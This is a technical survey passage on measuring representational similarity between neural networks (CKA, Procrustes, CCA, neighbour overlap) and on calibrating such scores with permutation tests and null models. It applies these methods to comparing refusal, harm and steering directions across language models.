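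Deleting all hundred variance-1 directions, which carry half the total variance, would still leave CKA at 0.95 but would lower Procrustes similarity to 0.71. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general rule in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing one component of a dataset with noise of the same variance. The loss in similarity grows with the square of the component's variance for CKA and in proportion to the variance for Procrustes.

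Some papers convert the cosine to an angle and rescale it so that 1 means perfect similarity, which spreads out the scores near the top. With the harm direction deleted, the angular score is 0.955 for Procrustes and 0.981 for CKA. The cosine and angular versions contain the same information, but a reader who does not know which one a paper uses could draw quite different conclusions from a Procrustes score of 0.9975 (cosine) and one of 0.955 (angular).

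A high Procrustes similarity can show that something in model B correlates with a given direction in model A, but only if that direction carries enough of A's variance. If nothing in B correlates with the direction, the similarity can be at most √(1 − p), where p is the direction's share of A's variance. A similarity of 0.9 therefore rules out complete absence only for directions that carry more than 19% of A's variance, and a similarity of 0.99 only for those that carry more than 2%. The harm direction in the example carries 0.5%, so neither score rules out its absence from B.

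### Do the scores track what models can do?

In real models, probes can lose much of their accuracy before CKA detectably changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers per activation, and deleted its principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance) one at a time, starting with the smallest. They called the deletion detectable once it changed the score more than retraining BERT with a different random seed did. They also tracked how well a linear probe could read a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components.

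| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) | Rank correlation with probe accuracy, deletion test | Rank correlation with accuracy on unusual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.57 |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components were left. The fourth column comes from a larger test with ten BERT models and many levels of deletion. In it, Ding and colleagues checked whether a larger distance between two sets of activations went with a larger difference in probe accuracy.

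CCA has an advantage on this test, but it is more sensitive to the random seed. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their seeds, weighted CCA put the two models' seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. With CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. With Procrustes distance, this was true only of layers at least four or five away. Retraining may add noise mainly to small components, which would make a measure that gives them little weight more stable across seeds. Such a measure can also miss a small component that matters.

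The last column of the table is closer to a safety question because it concerns behaviour on inputs unlike those used for the comparison. Ding and colleagues compared 100 versions of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds. The versions performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set designed to defeat a word-matching shortcut ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. In a harder test that also varied the pretraining seeds, no measure had a correlation above 0.25. Two models can therefore look alike on ordinary text but behave differently on the rare inputs that a safety monitor is meant to catch.

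Cloos, Li and colleagues tested whether data can reach a high score without the relevant information. They adjusted random noise until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1, then tried to decode the task from the result. In one dataset, where the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots, even a CKA near 1 did not guarantee that a decoder would do as well as it did on the recordings. No fixed threshold marks a "good" score, because the score needed to recover most of the information varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough in one, but another required more than 0.8.

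### Low scores between models that do the same thing

CKA can also be low for models that work in the same way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a subset of the activations, even a single outlier, far enough in any one direction lowers linear CKA to a limit that is usually small. They also moved some of an image classifier's activations without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

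Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers to match a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin with almost no loss of accuracy. They say they do not mean to discredit CKA, since many applications may never involve such shifts. They recommend particular caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, which is often true of downloaded open models.

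A shift of this kind is quite plausible for safety-relevant directions, because a difference in means is itself a shift between two groups of prompts. In the 110-direction example, suppose half the prompts are harmful and lie at +1 on the harm direction, and the harmless ones lie at −1. Further safety training might push the groups apart to +10 and −10 and leave everything else unchanged. The harm direction is then identical in both models, and a threshold at zero separates the groups in both. But CKA between the models is only 0.34, while Procrustes similarity is 0.85.

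Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure matters little if networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no spare units. They prove, under these and further assumptions, that if an affine map connects two networks at two adjacent layers, their individual units must also match. However, for one of the two types of network they study, the theorem allows each unit to have a different scale in the two networks, and differences in scale lowered CKA in the last example. The theorem also concerns layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, whereas researchers usually look for refusal directions in the residual stream, which has no such units.

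### Which score works best?

The broadest comparison so far, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets and found that none was best overall. Each of its six tests used models whose relative similarity could be established independently of the measures, either from the models' predictions or from how the models were trained. For example, models trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on random labels.

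Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph neural networks. A form of nearest-neighbour overlap was best for vision models. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and RSA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models.

This is a reasonable default for comparing whole layers, but the recommendation is based on an average over six tests, most of which have little to do with single features. In the most relevant one, the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on data with artificial clues to the correct label, varied how often the clues were right between groups, and checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more alike. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, Procrustes distance 0.43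 and the best neighbour-based measures 0.64, where 1 is perfect. On the same models, CKA scored 0.96 for ordering layers by their distance from each other. So a measure that is excellent at recognising layers can still be poor at detecting which feature a model relies on.

All the language tests except the layer test also used only the final hidden layer. The models were BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned as classifiers. The ranking may differ for the middle layers of a large chat model.

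Similarity measures sometimes agree closely. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to scenes, CKA and RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. But CKA scored one visual region relatively higher and early visual areas lower, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

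### What global scores are good for

Global scores are most useful for questions about whole layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which popularised CKA for neural networks in 2019, used it to find corresponding layers in networks of different depth and design. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran a similar test on image classifiers trained from different seeds. They checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer in the same position in the other. In a convolutional network, CKA matched layers correctly in 96% of cases, Procrustes distance in 19% and weighted CCA in 12.5%, which is the chance rate for eight layers. In a transformer, the architecture closer to language models, CKA matched layers correctly in only 35% of cases and Procrustes distance in 18%.

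CKA can therefore help researchers choose which layers to compare, although it is less reliable for transformers. If they compute it on neutral text, the choice of layers does not depend on how well the refusal or deception directions match, which avoids part of the problem with searching over layers.

Procrustes similarity has the advantage of also producing an alignment map, whereas CKA and RSA produce only a number. A high CKA suggests that a good map exists for the dominant directions, but the direction of interest still needs its own test.

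### Scores for a single behaviour

Changing the inputs can make a global score more relevant. If the prompts in the 110-direction example varied mainly in how harmful they were, so that the harm direction had variance 100, deleting it would lower CKA to 0.31. But two models whose activations had nothing in common except the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts would then score 0.90. On such prompts, a high CKA shows mainly that both models separate the two groups, which researchers already know if they have found a working direction in each.

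*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tests a version of CKA that uses generated inputs to compare image classifiers. For each test image, the method generates another input that the first model represents in the same way, then computes CKA on the new inputs. This shows whether the second model ignores the same differences between inputs as the first. The scores sometimes differed considerably from how well one network could use the other's activations, so this version of CKA does not replace a test of function either.

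*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA is an average over all the ways of labelling the prompts. If z is a list of labels, one per prompt, and a linear readout is penalised only for the size of its weights, the best readout of z from model A has weights proportional to Aᵀz, and the best readout from model B has weights proportional to Bᵀz. CKA measures how well the outputs of these two readouts agree on average when the labels are random. The division into harmful and harmless prompts therefore has no more influence on the score than any arbitrary division. A better approach is to change which labellings the score averages over.

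Harvey and colleagues mention an alternative, fixing z in advance. If z is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for equally many harmless ones, Aᵀz points along the difference in means. AAᵀz and BBᵀz list each model's harm score for every prompt, and their cosine measures how similar the two models' patterns of scores are. If z follows the harm direction in the 110-direction example, this cosine is 1 when the models share only that direction, and also when one model separates the groups ten times as widely. When one model lacks the direction, all its scores are zero and the cosine is undefined.

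The same comparison works for any pair of directions, including probes. Once each model is reduced to one score per prompt, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of scores, and Procrustes similarity equals the absolute correlation. Computing the correlation requires no alignment map, but it does not show that one model's direction would work in the other. Showing that requires a map and a test of behaviour.

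Researchers can also compare small subspaces, such as the span of several refusal directions in each model. This would suit the finding by Wang, Miehling and colleagues that distinct directions within one model gave comparable control over refusal. CCA is a sensible measure here because a five-dimensional subspace has far fewer dimensions than there are prompts. CCA also weights weak and strong directions in the subspace equally. But researchers have to choose each subspace without reference to the other model, because searching for the best-matching subspaces would itself raise the score.

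For all of these restricted scores, the prompts used for the comparison should differ from those used to estimate the directions, because in a high-dimensional space a difference in means separates its own training prompts almost automatically. If the prompts fall into two clear groups, any two directions that separate them will also produce correlated scores. Computing the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts removes this effect and shows whether the models' scores also reflect the same differences in degree within each group.

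## How high a similarity score does chance produce?

A similarity score means little until we know what unrelated models would score, and for several common measures that baseline is far from zero. With 1,024 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers each, two models with nothing in common can have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of about 0.8. To find the baseline, researchers need a null model, a procedure that generates the scores expected if the claimed relationship did not exist.

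### Why unrelated activations look alike

CKA is the cosine between two tables of dot products, each with one row and one column per prompt. Suppose every activation in models A and B consists of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of an activation with itself is close to d. The dot product of two different activations is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. For d = 4,096, these values are about 4,096 and 64.

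The large values lie on the diagonal of each table, where a prompt meets itself, so they line up even if the models are unrelated. With n prompts, the diagonals add nd² to the dot product between the two tables. The other entries nearly cancel in that dot product, but their squares still add about n²d to the squared length of each table. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 prompts, d/n is 4 and CKA is 4/5. It would be 0.94 with 256 prompts and 0.29 with 10,000.

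A real relationship raises the score only slightly above such a baseline. Suppose the two models share enough structure for a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited prompts. Only the off-diagonal entries can reflect this shared structure, and they make up a fifth of each table's squared length, so the score on 1,024 prompts rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if the width grows while the number of prompts stays fixed, the score of two such models approaches 1 however little they share.

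The baseline for Procrustes similarity is higher still, because a rotation can carry one set of nearly perpendicular activations close to another. For the same random data, with d at least as large as n, it is about 1 − n/(4d), or 0.94 in the example. RSA has a baseline near zero because it compares only pairs of different prompts, leaving out the diagonal. The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of neighbours k rather than on the width. Each of a prompt's k neighbours in model A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in model B, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 prompts.

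Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, which lowers the baseline for CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA over all random pairings of n prompts as √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1), where P_A and P_B are the two models' effective dimensions. A model's effective dimension is the square of its total variance divided by the sum of its squared variances. For the 110-direction model from the previous section, this is 200²/1,100, or about 36. Measured on 1,024 prompts, the effective dimension is about 35, and the chance level for two such models is 0.034. A model's nominal width can therefore be a poor guide to its baseline.

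In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that an argument from independent random numbers carries over to trained models. They suggest that wider models score as more alike because extra width lets a model store its features closer to right angles, so the features interfere less and the shared structure shows more clearly. But Gröger and colleagues also measured the chance level in two families of trained image models, using the same 1,024 images, and found that it rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88). Width therefore does raise the baseline in trained models, although Bangachev and colleagues could still be right that it increases the real similarity too.

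### Removing the diagonal

One solution is to leave out the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) recommends debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal of each table to zero before centring it. The centring still subtracts row and column averages, but uses slightly different divisors to allow for the missing entries. The cosine between the resulting tables can range from −1 to 1 and averages zero for unrelated data.

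Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. According to an approximation they cite, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. In their simulations, ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The brain scans (fMRI) covered 720 pictures, with about 1,000 measurements per picture in the primary visual cortex. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the correct pictures than when the pairs were shuffled, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) it was no different. The debiased version was zero for shuffled data, small but positive for the fMRI data, and zero for the MEG data. It was also the only version to recover the known pattern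 that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. A researcher who saw only the ordinary scores would have concluded that both kinds of recording matched the networks well.

Shi and colleagues show that the standard deviation of debiased CKA over random pairings is √(2 / (n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 prompts. Even a score of 0.01 would then be clear evidence of a very weak relationship. But the correction applies only to CKA, and it doesn't account for a search over layers. A permutation test can account for the search and also works with other similarity measures.

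### Shuffling the prompts

A permutation test estimates the baseline from the models' own activations, without assuming anything about their distribution:

1. Compute the similarity score with the correct pairing, so that row i in both models comes from the same prompt.
2. Shuffle the rows of model B. Each model's activations are the same as before, but the rows no longer correspond.
3. Recompute the score, including any fitting. For Procrustes similarity, this means finding a new best rotation.
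4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the original, and call this number b.

The p-value is (b + 1) / (K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the correct pairing. With 999 shuffles and b = 4, it is 5/1,000. The added ones count the correct pairing as another random pairing because, if the models were unrelated, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles are all distinct and none is the original order.

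The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which is about 0.005 for 200 shuffles and 0.002 for 500. Many software packages report b/K instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth explain in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) why this is dangerous when researchers run many tests. The usual corrections multiply each p-value by a number that depends on how many tests there are, so a p-value of zero stays zero. Even with the correct formula, too few shuffles can make significance impossible. In a study of 204 pairs of models with 500 shuffles each, the strictest correction (Bonferroni) would turn the smallest possible p-value into 204/501, or 0.41, so no pair could reach significance. Such a study needs more shuffles or a correction that limits the share of false discoveries instead.

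The test also assumes that the prompts are interchangeable. If 1,024 prompts consist of 128 requests with eight paraphrases each, the sample contains closer to 128 independent items than 1,024. An ordinary shuffle treats every prompt as independent, which makes the result look too certain. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping, for example by moving all eight paraphrases together.

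A p-value shows whether a score exceeds chance but not by how much. For that, Gröger and colleagues rescale the score. They take the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and compute

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ),

setting negative values to zero. In the random example, τ is about 0.80, so a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.25. This is the value that unlimited prompts would have given. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of single-word directions, where the Procrustes similarity was 0.77 for matched words and 0.40 for shuffled ones, the same formula gives roughly 0.62.

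Shuffling adds little computation for most measures. It only reorders the rows and columns of the tables of dot products, so Gröger and colleagues could run 200 shuffles of linear CKA in 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. Procrustes similarity is slower because each shuffle needs a new matrix factorisation.

### Searching over layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If their scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which reduces the effective number of draws, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

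The chance level can also differ between layers. A search for the highest CKA favours layers with a high effective dimension, because their chance level is higher. Larger models can therefore look more similar to others, since they usually have both more layers to search and wider layers.

The remedy is to repeat the whole search for every shuffle. Researchers apply the same shuffle to all layers of model B, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. They then recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and keep the highest. After K shuffles, they compare the original maximum with these K maxima. Statisticians have used this approach since the 1990s, when Westfall and Young introduced it for testing many hypotheses at once.

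Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that this maximum still rose as they added layers, up to 128 per model. The calibrated maximum did not rise when they instead recomputed the maximum across all layer pairs within each shuffle.

The same principle applies to every other choice that depends on the scores. If researchers try several token positions, ways of normalising the activations, or sets of prompts and report the best result, they have to try the same options on each shuffle and take the best result there too. Otherwise the p-value is for a simpler analysis than the one they ran.

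### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

The most prominent test of these methods concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and their captions through language models. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured the overlap, using the pair of layers that gave the highest score. Stronger language models overlapped more with vision models. The evidence came mainly from this measure, since CKA showed only what they called "a very weak trend".

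Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and included the layer search in each shuffle. For each measure, they calculated how strongly its similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
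| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs, because the calculation was expensive. The other rows use all 204.

The trend weakened considerably for the measures that compare whole spaces but hardly changed for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on how close they are. The clearest evidence that models don't converge on distances comes from a variant of CKA that responds mainly to the distances between very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance.

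### What converges, if anything?

Several papers in 2026 disputed this conclusion. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the neighbour overlap reflects only coarse similarity. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles in the set. Among millions, its nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those of its caption in a language model are captions about the same make.

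A similarity score can be far above chance even when two models agree very little. Enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items reduced the overlap at k = 10 between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008, although the overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection. The chance level fell even faster, so 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but the two models disagree on more than 99% of the nearest neighbours.

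Overlap was much higher between models that process the same kind of input, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. This comparison is more relevant to safety directions, which researchers usually compare between language models. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in image collections. As the collections grew from 256 to 16,384 items, the overlap at k = 10 between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it hardly changed between copies trained from different random seeds of Pythia-410M, a small language model. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours span shorter distances as a collection grows.

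Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend with capability continued in newer language models. The trend levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where extrapolating it from 2024 predicted the new models' scores worse than using their average would have. It partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that only local structure converges. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap survived calibration in all 204 pairs and rose with capability, much like neighbour overlap. Agreement weakened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths. Under a rule that removes about 60% of a link's weight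 if its lengths in the two models differ by 10%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. They conclude that models share relationships between inputs at every scale, but not distances.

However, the spanning tree may be less global than it appears, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links also overlapped more than chance would predict in nearly all model pairs, but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size. The tree results therefore add little to the evidence for convergence beyond nearest neighbours.

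Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that the whole-space trend was spurious. When the score is the best of many layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and that need not be the pair with the highest score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although with only three sizes neither correlation is statistically reliable. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

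Their objection concerns the size of the calibrated score. The p-value is still valid because each shuffle goes through the same search. Choosing the layers beforehand avoids the problem, and debiased CKA should too, because its baseline is zero at every layer. Calibration indeed changed the trend in debiased CKA by no more than 0.06 within each of the four families. Such a small change is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table, although Gröger and colleagues calculated their correlation across all families at once.

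Other choices matter as much as calibration. In one model family, with the layers fixed at mid-depth, Shi and colleagues found a CKA trend of 0.70 when they followed Huh and colleagues in limiting extreme activation values before scaling each activation to length one. Without that limit, the CKA trend was −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap also reversed.

The disagreement is partly about what "converge" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis cannot be assessed until its proponents specify which differences between representations they want to ignore. Agreement on a small set of inputs is almost automatic if any invertible linear map is allowed, as it is for CCA, but if all distances have to match, models with different widths and training objectives will generally not count as converging.

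### What rejecting this null leaves open

In Gröger and colleagues' study, all 204 model pairs differed significantly from chance on both whole-space and neighbour measures. Most had a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles, even though one model in each pair processed images and the other text. Two language models that read the same prompts will almost certainly pass this test too, because they only need to both represent something about the prompts, such as their topic or length.

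The 110-direction example shows that this provides little information about a particular direction. If one model lacks the harm direction and the models are otherwise identical, their CKA is 0.9995 against a chance level of about 0.034, and no shuffled score will come close. If the models instead share only the harm direction, their debiased CKA is about 0.0009. With 1,024 prompts, that is less than one standard deviation of the shuffled scores, so the test would usually detect no relationship.

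## What match would one direction show by chance, and what is the most it could show?

A cosine of 0.3 between two models' refusal directions could be very strong evidence that they share the direction, or no evidence at all, depending on two reference values. The floor is the cosine that unrelated directions would reach in the same space. The ceiling is the cosine that two noisy estimates of the same direction would reach. Tests of whole-space similarity don't give either value, so researchers have to measure both for the direction itself.

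### How similar are unrelated directions?

If all directions are equally likely, the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/d, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering vectors estimated from text with vectors for the same concepts estimated from images, and counts any cosine above two standard deviations, or about 0.03, as above this chance baseline.

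This standard is too lenient if activations vary mostly along a few directions. If differences between groups of prompts all lie within eight dominant dimensions, the cosines between random directions in that space have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35, and over 40% of random pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.3. More generally, if random directions have the same covariance as the activations, the standard deviation of their cosines is roughly one over the square root of the effective dimension. The 110-direction model has an effective dimension of 36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.17.

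Chat models can have an effective dimension close to eight. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured it at the token just before the model's answer, where the decision to refuse is readable. It was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B. At that token in Qwen, the refusal and moral-judgment directions had a cosine of 0.32. If all directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space were equally likely, this would be 19 standard deviations from zero. But under the null that accounted for the low effective dimension, the 95th percentile was 0.42, so the cosine is not evidence that the two directions are related.

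Matching the covariance can also make the test useless by producing a null that almost no real match could exceed. At other token positions, a few coordinates of an activation can take very large values and dominate the covariance. One coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen, and one accounted for 32% in Llama. Random directions drawn with that covariance nearly all point the same way. The 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo.

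The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before estimating the directions and the null. This raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Tsatsos met the same problem when comparing the harm directions of base models and their successors. For one base model, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data the probes used. After standardising, the choice of which model's standard deviations to use changed the cosine by at most 0.025 at any layer. Standardising also changes the angles between directions, so researchers should choose the scaling in advance and apply it to the null as well.

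### What each null keeps fixed

Isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, match the original direction only in length. Outperforming them shows only that the original direction does better than an arbitrary one. Random directions drawn from the dominant principal components, or from the full covariance, also preserve the shape of the activation space. Comparing against them tests whether the result depends on this particular direction or whether any high-variance direction would produce it.

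Shuffled-label directions also keep the prompts and the estimation method. Researchers randomly reassign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and recompute the difference in means. If the prompts come in pairs, such as two answers to one question, researchers can instead swap the labels within each pair with probability one half, which gives a sign-randomized direction. Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) calls its directions label-shuffled, although it builds them by swapping labels within pairs.

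Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so a fair test of steering must match more than length. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore includes a stronger control, which uses random directions scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the tested vector does.

### Near copies among the controls

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used the same kind of matching to compare one steering vector with three families of controls. The vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They estimated it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences within pairs of contrasting prompts. They then measured how far it shifted the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 items.

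They drew 960 directions, 320 from each of three families, and scaled each one to change the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.09 and 0.11). The tested vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
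|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The vector passed against the first two families, with a p-value of 0.009 after correction for the three comparisons. Against sign-randomized directions the p-value was 5/321, or 0.016, which would have passed at the conventional 5% threshold but missed the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Their full criterion also covered the items on which steering worked worst, where the vector failed against all three families, but they had not established how often this part of the test would detect a real effect.

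The four sign-randomized directions that beat the vector were nearly copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. This happens because reversing pairs at random doesn't remove what the pairs have in common. Suppose each pair's difference has length 5, with a component of 3 along a shared direction and a component of 4 along a direction of its own. After random reversals, both components mostly cancel in the average, but they shrink at the same rate, so rescaling the result makes the shared part as prominent as it was within a single pair. The cosine with the original vector therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.6 (3/5), whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000.

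The corresponding ratio in Qwen3-14B was 0.606, close to the measured 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign-randomized directions for three sets of paired prompts at seven layers each, in two related series of Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine was between 0.44 and 0.92 in all 21 cases. Shuffling unpaired labels has a similar effect when the two groups are far apart, because one shuffled group will usually contain a few more harmful prompts than the other, and this imbalance points along the harm direction.

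The test is still valid despite the overlap, because if the order within each pair were arbitrary, the original vector would be one of the possible sign patterns and equally likely to take any rank among them, however similar they are. But a vector that represents a real concept may fail to stand out because some of the controls represent nearly the same concept, so failing the test doesn't show that the vector lacks a specific effect. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the controls and the tested vector, which requires no further model runs.

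A direction could pass this test without tracking sycophancy. In their pairs, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the direction might only separate those two words. Such confounds, covered in the next section, can be serious. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that some steering effects followed an answer's letter rather than its meaning, even after they subtracted the effect of random directions.

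The 960 interventions also show that vectors with similar effects can point in quite different directions. Isotropic directions had on average 26.5% of the tested vector's effect, so a steering effect should be compared with that of random directions rather than with zero. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the tested vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool three families of directions. Still, a direction carried over from another model could steer almost as well as the native one while being far from parallel to it.

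### What a match between models has to beat

The map used to align two models can also produce a match between their directions. Researchers can test for this by fitting the same kind of map on mismatched inputs, as Bosco and Srinivasan did when they carried a harm probe into Falcon-Mamba. Murphy and Brostow ran the same check on a more distant transfer, from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. They rotated the difference between two word directions, such as "elephant" minus "dog", into the model's image-processing part and added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs. The model's answers placed the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0% when they fitted the rotation on shuffled words.

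Passing this test rules out a map that matches arbitrary inputs, but any map that captures a real correspondence will pass, so the test doesn't show that the match is specific to refusal or deception. To check that, researchers need to put the directions of unrelated concepts through the same map. Suppose the map sends model A's refusal direction to a direction in model B that has a cosine of 0.6 with B's own refusal direction. If A's directions for politeness and formal language, once mapped, have cosines of about 0.5 with B's refusal direction, most of the match has nothing to do with refusal. Researchers can also compare each unrelated concept with its own counterpart in B to see how well concepts transfer in general. If most of them reach 0.6, refusal transfers about as well as anything else, which supports a general similarity between the models but not one specific to refusal.

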